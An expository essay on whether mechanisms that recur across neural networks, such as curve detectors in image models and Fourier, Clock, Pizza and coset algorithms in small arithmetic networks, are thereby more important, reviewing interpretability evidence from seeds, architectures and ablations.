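# Does a mechanism that recurs across neural networks matter more? Universality as evidence of significance in interpretability

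## Recurrence, importance and the argument that links them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, by examining the numbers inside them as well as the outputs themselves. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the computations that result. Training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers that connect one part of the network to the next, and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training data. Two networks that differ only in their seed (the random number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data) therefore end up with different weights. Researchers have nonetheless reported similar pieces in many such networks, and they have often treated a piece as more important because it recurs. Whether that is sound depends on what counts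 as the same piece and what "important" means.

### The parts of a network and how researchers test them

A neuron is a single number, computed from the layer before it, that changes with the input. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but others do not. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because of such cases, researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons' values. For example, researchers have found a direction for refusal in language models. Pushing a model's activations along this direction can make the model more or less likely to refuse a request. In their survey of the field, *Understanding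 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that the same model may represent refusal in other ways too.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, to which every component adds its output. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A previous-token head, for instance, attends mostly to the token just before the current one, so at "sat" in "the cat sat" it moves information about "cat" to "sat".

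A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a car detector whose incoming weights favour wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. The detector, the features that feed it and the weights between them form a small circuit.

Finding features by hand is slow, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) automates part of the search. An SAE is a second network that approximates a model's activations, h, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths, nearly all of which are zero. Standard training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the directions used. Each entry of z is called a latent.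 If a latent is active on passages about coffee and inactive elsewhere, a researcher will probably label it "coffee", but the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests that the label may prove wrong on closer inspection.

None of this shows that a component contributes to the output. Ablation tests that by removing the component's contribution (setting it to zero or to its average) and measuring what changes. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 20% after a researcher ablates one head. The survey's necessity score is one minus the ratio of the second accuracy to the first, here 0.75. But removing almost anything may do some harm, so Barez and colleagues recommend a matched random control, which ablates the same number of randomly chosen components. If that lowers accuracy to 60%, the control scores 0.25, and only the gap between the two scores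 is evidence that the chosen head in particular matters.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another input or another model. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is", substitute an activation recorded on "The capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. One common score divides the change the patch produces by the total difference between the two original runs. A value near 1 means the patched component carries most of what distinguishes the two runs.

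### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks: features are their fundamental units, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third is the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues called all three "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of an idea even at the risk of such an error.

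"Zoom In" described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. A couple of low-level visual features, including curve detectors, had appeared in several image architectures and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. Earlier work had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons can represent different features. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same images. According to the paper, a proper demonstration would characterise several features, show that the same features form in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

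The answer would shape the research. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models "of particular societal importance" and hope that these stopped changing every year. In that passage, "importance" refers to models, and nothing ranks a universal feature above a local one.

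Later writers divided the hypothesis into strong and weak forms but defined them differently. For Barez and colleagues, weak universality means that networks converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality means that their internal representations converge as well. They find reasonable support for the weak form and less for the strong, partly because recent work has shown that the usual measures of similarity are fragile. Bereska and Gavves (2024), whose version *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts, distinguish the forms by what causes the convergence. Their strong form holds that there are basic computations all models must arrive at, while their weak form holds that models given the same task, data and architecture will converge on similar features.

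### What recurs, and across what

A claim of recurrence is incomplete until it specifies what varied. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) lists possible variations in the model, its data and its training. Six kinds of recurrence matter for the cases in the coming sections.

| Recurrence across | What changes | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Starting weights, often data order | Architecture, size, data, training method |
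| Sizes | Number and width of layers | General design, data |
| Architectures | How the components connect | Task, often the data |
| Training data | The text or images | Architecture, kind of task |
| Fine-tunes of one base model | The additional training | The weights from which it began |
| Contexts within one model | The input: its language, topic or task | The entire network |

Gurnee and colleagues treat a new seed as the smallest of these changes, and they study it first to bound how much similarity to expect under larger ones. The last two rows differ from the rest. Fine-tuned copies of a base model (versions given further training for a purpose) share its original training, and a mechanism that one model uses in several contexts does not bear directly on the universality hypothesis. Both still count as recurrence in everyday usage.

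Even with the variation fixed, two networks can match in one respect and differ in another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) notes that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 1 of layer 3 in one transformer need not correspond to head 1 of layer 3 in another. He therefore proposes five respects in which a finding may carry over. Components correspond in function if they meet the same definition of what they do, wherever they sit. They correspond in position if they lie at a similar depth, and in development if they appear after a similar amount of training. They correspond relationally if they connect to other components in similar ways. For example, an induction head, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, works together with a previous-token head, and a researcher can look for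 that pairing in other models. They correspond in configuration if they share a region or shape in the space of weights or activations. Trott thinks function is probably the only respect strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, but agreement in the others adds confidence.

Trott tried the scheme on previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he measured the share of attention each head gave to the preceding token. Strong previous-token heads emerged in all four sizes at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and one curve fitted to every network accounted for 95% of the variance in the strongest head's score. In larger models, the heads emerged slightly earlier and reached higher peak scores. Their location was much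 less consistent. Among the smallest models, the head formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. As Trott acknowledges, he recorded only where the heads attend and did not test their role in the models' predictions, so the result is good evidence that the heads recur but does not show how much they matter.

Networks can also share an algorithm without sharing the parts that carry it out. Gurnee and colleagues describe four levels at which networks may agree: the input-output behaviour, the steps that compute it, the information in the representations, and the individual components. Two transformers trained to sort strings might both sort correctly by the same steps but use different neurons and heads to carry them out. Whether a researcher finds universality can therefore depend on the level chosen. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that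 networks trained from different random seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation. The directions in two such networks disagree when compared directly but line up once one set is rotated, so a researcher will report universality only if the comparison allows the rotation.

### Three senses of "significant"

A mechanism may be significant in a general sense, even if it has no application, because we can learn something from it about neural networks as a class. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, value universal behaviours for this reason, since what appears across many systems and settings clarifies which phenomena need explaining.

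A mechanism is causally significant if removing it changes the network's outputs. Researchers measure this with ablation and patching, always relative to a chosen behaviour and score. In their framework for evaluating interpretability claims, Barez and colleagues treat causal significance and the stability of a finding across seeds as separate dimensions with separate formulas, and a high value on one does not by definition imply a high value on the other.

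A mechanism has practical significance if it affects behaviour that someone has reason to care about, and the following sections call this "consequence". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list several such concerns, including monitoring systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing what models do, and predicting how they will act in new situations. They also report the engineer's complaint that understanding without a practical use misses the point. A head that determined whether a model wrote "which" or "that" would have causal significance but, for most purposes, very little practical significance. A mechanism that made a model conceal its aims would have a great deal of both, even if it occurred in only one model.

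### The argument in premises

The reasoning that leads from recurrence to importance seldom appears in full. Laid out, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A mechanism that researchers find repeatedly, in networks trained separately, is not an accident of one training run.
2. Training keeps what lowers the loss and tends to remove what does not.
3. So a mechanism that recurs probably lowers the loss, which is to say that it does important work.

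The first premise addresses a real weakness in the literature. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training, so a circuit found in GPT-2 Small may or may not exist in GPT-2 Medium or in the same model trained from another seed. Comparing seeds helps researchers separate durable mechanisms from accidental ones. Averaging over seeds also assumes that details peculiar to one seed are noise, and they want researchers to make that assumption openly.

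The second premise rests on how training works. Each step moves the weights in a direction that should reduce the loss. Many training procedures also apply weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so large weights tend to persist only if they reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues rely on this when they treat large weights in a neuron as a sign that the neuron is important. Trott similarly expects mechanisms with a clear link to the training objective to be the most likely to appear across models. One example is tracking the preceding token, which plainly helps a model predict the next one.

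"Important" in the third line strictly has the causal sense, meaning that the network would predict its training data worse without the mechanism. To conclude that the mechanism also has practical significance, we must further assume that the behaviour people care about depends on the same work that lowers the average loss. General significance requires less, because a mechanism's recurrence across networks is a fact about networks in general, or at least about those in the sample, whatever the mechanism does.

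Gurnee and colleagues use this reasoning as a search strategy. They suggest that researchers who want to find important features and circuits should "look for that which is universal". They add that mechanisms common to many models are likely to be more fundamental and deserve priority, even if many other mechanisms are not universal.

They also give a reason based on saving effort, since the degree of universality affects which research is tractable and important. If mechanisms recur, a detailed analysis of one model helps with the next, and months of manual work on a single circuit may be worthwhile. If every model has its own mechanisms, that work achieves little, and researchers would do better to build automated methods that they can rerun on each model, or to monitor higher-level representations of particular interest. This reason applies even to minor mechanisms, because one found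 everywhere could take little work to study per model explained. It supports giving recurring mechanisms more attention, which is a different conclusion from line 3, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Other reasons why a mechanism might recur

Shared data is the most obvious rival explanation for recurrence. Different seeds of one model family are normally trained on the same text, and separate families are trained on similar material. Biderman and colleagues note that when developers have released or described their training data, it is often at least 90% English. A mechanism may therefore recur because the same pattern is present in all the networks' training data. The mechanism could still lower the loss in each network, but its recurrence would be evidence about the data, such as English text, and only indirectly about networks.

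Some mechanisms are also easy for any network of a given architecture to learn. For example, attention makes it easy for every transformer to retrieve earlier tokens. In layers of neurons, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This distinguishes individual neurons from arbitrary directions and may make different networks more likely to develop matching neurons. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the great majority of research is on transformers, so it does not separate what is specific to that architecture from what is more general.

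Models may also share a mechanism because they were fine-tuned from the same base model. They start from identical weights, so whatever they have in common may simply have survived fine-tuning. Finding a mechanism in ten such models therefore doesn't amount to ten independent confirmations. Trott raises the broader problem that the models available for study exist because of particular research or commercial interests, and are not a representative sample of the models that could exist.

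Finally, the resemblance may come from the method used to find it. An SAE returns a sparse list of directions because it is trained to, and Barez and colleagues note that such methods can recover interpretable features even from a model without the overcrowded representations they are meant to untangle. As *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out, the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence, so a researcher must construct one, and a lenient matching rule will find more matches than a strict one. Barez and colleagues also complain that published work often reports chosen examples, or capabilities on which a method does well, and leaves out the failures and the simple baselines. If researchers search each new model with a method designed around a mechanism they already know, they will tend to find that mechanism again.

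## Curve detectors in image networks

Curve detectors were one of the two kinds of feature that Olah and colleagues offered as evidence for the universality hypothesis. They are also among the most closely studied neurons in any network. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected to spend a week studying ten of them in InceptionV1 but spent months. They chose curve detectors as a test case for the broader, disputed claim that neurons represent meaningful properties of images, rather than out of any particular interest in curves.

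### What a curve detector responds to

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, where each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A curve detector is a neuron that activates strongly wherever the image contains a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation, and less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. The ten detectors in layer mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover most of the 360 degrees. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on their activations.

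Several methods support this description. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise one neuron's activation, and for these neurons it always produces a curve. Cammarata and colleagues also measured tuning curves, which plot a neuron's activation against a property of the input, here orientation. When they rotated photographs that strongly activated one detector, its activation fell and the next detector's rose. They also drew their own curves. For the neuron they examined most closely, these drawings raised the activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

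The neuron matches its label imperfectly. It is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The team attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors, including faint curves he had missed. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

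### From edges to curves

Neurons in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles. By the third layer, some neurons respond to small concentric curves, and others to a line with short perpendicular lines coming off it. Many of these also respond weakly to a curve facing the opposite way, a response Cammarata and colleagues call an echo. The next layer, mixed3a, contains more recognisable curve detectors that still have echoes. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b take most of their input from these early curve detectors and from line detectors, and they have no echoes.

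A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. A short stretch of a long curve resembles a small curve at a similar angle, so a long curve in the right place activates early detectors all along the line of positive weights, and their contributions add up. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same line.

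This arrangement can also remove an echo, which is an early detector's weak response to a curve facing the opposite way. Say each early detector has an activation of 10 for a curve at its own orientation and 2 for the opposite one. The later neuron adds the activation of the detector that shares its orientation and subtracts that of the opposite detector. A curve at the right orientation then gives 10 − 2 = 8, while one facing the other way gives 2 − 10 = −8, which the network sets to zero. The same pattern of weights appears, rotated, for each orientation.

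High-low frequency detectors are less intuitive. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of their input region and smooth or blurred content on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background. Their strongest incoming weights come from two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to coarse texture, both mostly regardless of angle. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-texture group on one side and negative weights on the other, with the signs reversed for the coarse-texture group. The placement of these sides determines the detector's orientation.

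### Which networks have them

Olah and colleagues showed examples of both families from four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported finding such low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on the Places365 dataset, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch, but gave no count. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* adds InceptionV4 and a few candidate neurons in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. That family therefore recurs across six architectures and, less certainly, in networks trained on a second dataset.

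For curve detectors, the published comparison rests largely on feature visualisations that researchers judged by eye to be similar. Cammarata and colleagues left the comparison between models for a separate publication. The evidence for high-low frequency detectors is more extensive. In four of the networks, these detectors lie between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, and each network's family of detectors covers the full range of orientations. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, their incoming weights also separate into a fine-texture part and a coarse-texture part, as they do in InceptionV1. In Trott's terms, the high-low frequency detectors correspond in function, position and relation to other components.

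Both families recur across architectures, but neither comparison gives a rate. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, but they did not say how many models that was. It is also unclear how different two visualisations would have had to be for the researchers to reject a match.

### Replacing visual judgement with a count

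Five years earlier, Li, Yosinski and colleagues had measured recurrence across seeds in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four networks of a slightly modified AlexNet design on ImageNet with different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The researchers then ran the same images through the networks and correlated each unit's activations with those of every unit in the same layer of another network.

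In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched had correlations near 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared a core set of features, but each also had units without a close counterpart in the other. The average match was closest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth. When they used mutual information instead of correlation, which also captures nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

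Two networks can represent the same feature even when a unit in one has no counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one, even though both networks represent faces equally well.

Later work on InceptionV1 suggests that curve detectors could raise the same difficulty. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares the resulting curve latents with the original neurons. The neurons leave gaps between orientations. The latents fill most of these gaps, but each still covers only a narrow range. A method that groups directions into blocks captured every orientation in a single block. On this account, the network represents orientation as one continuous quantity,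 which both neurons and latents divide into ranges. Two networks could divide the same quantity at different angles, and counting matched neurons would then understate what they have in common.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to networks with much less in common. It studied five models that analyse images, trained with labels, captions or neither, and three that generate images. The procedure produces 1,600 images with one of the generators, records each unit's activation on every image, and keeps a pair of units only if each is among the other's five closest matches. Matching several models to the same generator gives a shared dictionary, typically of about 50 concepts, which include contours, the colour red, and object parts such as noses and ears.

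However, a unit can rank among another unit's five closest matches without matching it closely, so Olah and colleagues' worry about fur texture and dogs' bodies still applies. The result is better evidence that networks have units with similar responses than that they compute those responses in the same way.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a stricter rule, counting two neurons as matched only if each was the other's closest match. In vision models with roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. It grew as a power of the total, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matched ones, so their share of the total would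 fall by 60%.

### What the detectors do for the network

There is much less evidence about what these units contribute to a network's answers than there is that they recur. Cammarata and colleagues claim that curves cause the neurons to activate, and feature visualisation supports this because it changes the pixels specifically to raise the activation. That claim concerns the neurons' input, and does not establish whether the neurons affect the classification. *Causal scrubbing*, an article about testing explanations of neural networks, makes a similar distinction. It treats the curve work as explaining why a neuron's activation depends on a curve's orientation, and contrasts it with analyses that explain why a model has low loss.

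Outgoing weights provide indirect evidence that a detector matters. Curve detectors feed neurons in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest combined weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. These weights show how the detectors could affect the output. But boundary detectors also receive information about edges and colour contrast, so they might work almost as well without the high-low frequency detectors.

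Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their understanding of the learned circuit by using its core ideas to set the weights of an artificial version by hand. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons' activations approximated those of the natural ones. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood how the detectors work, since a mistaken account would probably not have produced a working copy. But similar activations do not show how much InceptionV1's accuracy depends on detecting curves.

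That would take a different experiment, in which a researcher ablated the natural curve neurons and compared the loss of accuracy with a matched random control. Inserting the artificial neurons would then show how much of that loss they recovered. *Curve Detectors* mentions ablation by editing circuits as a technique that came out of the project, but gives no figure for classification without the ten neurons. A small effect would be hard to interpret, because InceptionV1 also has "double curve" detectors, which respond to two orientations and help to fill the gaps between the ten. To remove curve information, a researcher would have to ablate those as well, or the whole block that *Structuring Sparsity* identified.

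The 2015 networks reached almost identical accuracy even though each had units that the others lacked, so a network does not need those particular units to perform at that level. An individual network might still depend heavily on its own unshared units, and finding out would require ablating them.

*Rosetta Neurons* comes closer to an intervention. In one experiment, the researchers searched for the generator input that would best reproduce a given photograph. Requiring matched units to have similar activations in the generator and the image-analysis models improved the reconstructions, raising a standard measure of pixel accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In other experiments, they edited images by altering the activation pattern of matched units and searching for a generator input that would produce the altered pattern. The matched units evidently carry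 usable information about an image's content and layout. But a new generator input changes other activations too, and none of these experiments tests whether matched units matter more to their own networks than unmatched ones do.

Dravid and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why neurons that match across networks might matter more. In their model, a network has more features to represent than neurons, and some features reduce the loss more than others. The importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1, so importance falls steeply down the ranking. A network can lower its loss by giving the most important features their own neurons and having the rest share neurons. Different networks can mix features differently, so the neurons that match are mostly those devoted to one important feature.

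This model puts the argument from recurrence to importance in mathematical form and explains why the matched share should shrink as networks grow. However, it assumes that the features are important. The counts fit its prediction, but they do not show that deleting a matched neuron would do more harm than deleting an unmatched one. The model also allows for important features among the mixed neurons, where neuron-by-neuron matching would tend to miss them.

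### Natural images and convolution

A simpler explanation is that almost any network trained on photographs will develop these detectors. Researchers widely accept that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at one angle, in their first layer. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges in a similar way. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and photographs contain plenty of both.

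Convolution explains only part of this. It makes a detector work at every position, but InceptionV1 had to learn the rotated copies. *Rosetta Neurons* also found units shared between convolutional networks and transformers, and the vision models in the 2026 study are all transformers. These results show that neurons can recur without a shared convolutional design, but they cover many kinds of unit and do not establish that transformers have the same curve detectors. Architecture alone is not enough to explain the shared units either. When Dravid and colleagues applied their matching procedure to untrained networks, they found very few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with size.

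The influence of natural images is harder to rule out. Places365 photographs have different subjects from those in ImageNet, but streets and kitchens also have curved outlines and out-of-focus backgrounds. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, high-low frequency detectors would not form on some conceivable synthetic datasets, but should form on most practical ones. Training the same architecture on images without changes from detailed to smooth texture would test this influence more directly than adding another network trained on photographs.

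Comparisons with animals also suggest that the structure of images, more than any detail of the network, determines which detectors form. Neuroscientists had already found curve-detecting neurons in animal visual cortex. Brains and InceptionV1 are built very differently and learn very differently, but both must recognise objects in the same visual world. Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks might predict a feature not yet found in animals. Olah and colleagues thought a successful prediction of that kind would be extremely strong evidence for universality. It would also strengthen the case that detectors depend mainly on the images.

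Natural images might produce the same detectors everywhere because those detectors are useful for many visual tasks, but a property can also recur without being useful in itself. Curve detectors in many networks, including some trained on Places365, respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues call this combing. They cite weak evidence of it in a macaque monkey, where one of the images that most strongly activated a neuron in visual area V4 was a circular shape with lines protruding from it. Combing might help networks recognise wheel spokes, clock markings or fur. Cammarata and colleagues also suggest that it may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector, in which case it would recur across networks, and perhaps across species, without being useful.

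## Modular addition and group operations in small networks

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow the experiment that is missing for curve detectors. Mathematicians understand the task completely, and researchers can run the network on every possible input. In the best cases, researchers can also write down the algorithm the network has learned, compare it across networks, and remove parts of it to measure how much worse the answers become.

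The simplest task is modular addition, which gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3, and scores each of the p possible answers. Researchers usually train it on part of the table of sums and test it on the rest. In a closely related task, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses a random 40% of the table for training. The remaining pairs combine the same elements in new ways, so a network must learn the rule to do well on them. Many such networks memorise the training pairs first and answer the others correctly only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking.

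### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b, then combines the two by the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

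Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which it can compute from these two values and the stored cosine and sine of wc. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4°, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, or one full turn plus 102.9°, and 102.9° is the position of 2. Adding a second frequency gives these scores:

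| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads by 0.38, and with two, by 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give two wrong answers a score of about 0.998, so a small error could change the result. Different wrong answers come close at different frequencies, so adding a few frequencies together separates the correct answer from all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p if the frequencies are random. For p = 113, the paper's formula guarantees that at least half the time, four random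 frequencies put the correct answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other.

There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, each frequency places the numbers 0 to 112 at the same 113 points on a circle, but in a different order. Multiplying every number by a suitable constant modulo 113 turns one order into another and keeps every correct sum correct, so no frequency suits the task better than any other.

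### From addition to other groups

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, such as the rotations of a polygon or the ways of rearranging five objects. The rule must be associative, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that networks combine the elements of any finite group by one general method, of which angle addition is a special case.

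Their method relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries. That total is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the total is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the earlier score. Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, the basic ones that combine to form all the others. For modular addition these correspond to the frequencies.

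Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and plain networks without attention on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five. (An even permutation is one that an even number of swaps can produce.) By their analysis, every network used the general method. But the representations varied by seed. Four networks trained on addition modulo 113 used these frequencies:

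- 16, 30 and 56
- 43, 49, 52 and 53
- 19, 25, 33 and 56
- 11, 12 and 18

Only 56 appears twice.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality and count against strong universality. They defined strong universality as requiring the same features and circuits in all similarly trained models, and weak universality as requiring only shared principles. Barez and colleagues later drew much the same distinction.

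For addition modulo a prime, the symmetry between frequencies makes this outcome unsurprising. The permutations of five objects are a better test, because their representations differ in size and usefulness. Over 50 seeds, networks most often learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records whether a permutation is even or odd, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. The networks also favoured the standard representation over a variant that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. So some representations are more likely than others, but neither simplicity nor efficiency fully predicts which ones a network will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the distribution of learned representations as an open problem.

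### The clock and the pizza

Networks differed more when their design varied as well as their seed. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59 for *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The method of adding angles, which they called the Clock, requires multiplying information about a by information about b, and attention makes this possible. They also trained a version with constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for a and b) before passing the sum to a layer of neurons.

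According to Zhong and colleagues, that version uses another method, which they named the Pizza. It finds the midpoint between a and b, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the line, as if from a pair of opposite pizza slices. The neurons need only compute absolute values, which is easy for them. The score for each candidate is

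|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. In the example with p = 7, the pairs (5, 4) and (6, 3) both have the answer 2. At frequency 1, the Clock gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.90 for the first pair and only 0.22 for the second, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Other frequencies put the numbers in a different order, so they can compensate for failures of this kind.

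To check which formula applied, the researchers restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock. They then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Networks with little attention mostly learned the Pizza and those with more mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock.

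Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail. The circular arrangement that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition is therefore a common result, but one that depends on the network's design and on how strictly researchers define a circle.

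### The coset dispute

The claim that group networks multiply matrices has also been disputed. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated Chughtai and colleagues' set-up for permutations of five and six objects and concluded that the networks instead sort permutations into cosets, equal-sized blocks whose members share a property such as "moves the object in place 5 to place 1".

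Suppose a neuron detects whether two permutations, applied one after the other, move the object in place 5 to place 1. They do this only if the first moves the object to the same place from which the second moves an object to place 1. The neuron's input from the first permutation is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where that permutation moves the object in place 5. Its input from the second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place's object that permutation moves to place 1. The two inputs add up to zero exactly when these places match.

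The neuron sets negative totals to zero, so it doesn't detect some mismatches. A second neuron with the signs reversed detects those. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify any permutation of five objects.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. In over 99.2% of neurons, the input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, usually far less. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two still reached 98% and 99%.

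Ablation alone could not settle the dispute, because Chughtai and colleagues had also shown that removing the parts their theory identified ruined performance. Stander and colleagues therefore looked for predictions specific to their account. If a neuron and its reversed partner together test for a total of zero, replacing the neurons' usual activation function with an absolute value should help, since one neuron could then perform the test that had required two. With this change, accuracy remained perfect and the loss fell. They also did not find the proposed matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1. They argued that the outputs resemble those of the matrix method because counting shared cosets produces similar scores.

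In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that helps reconcile the two accounts, one based on representations and the other on cosets. In the standard representation of permutations of five objects, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. If a neuron measures those vectors along one direction, its input from each permutation takes one of at most five values, and that input is therefore constant on cosets.

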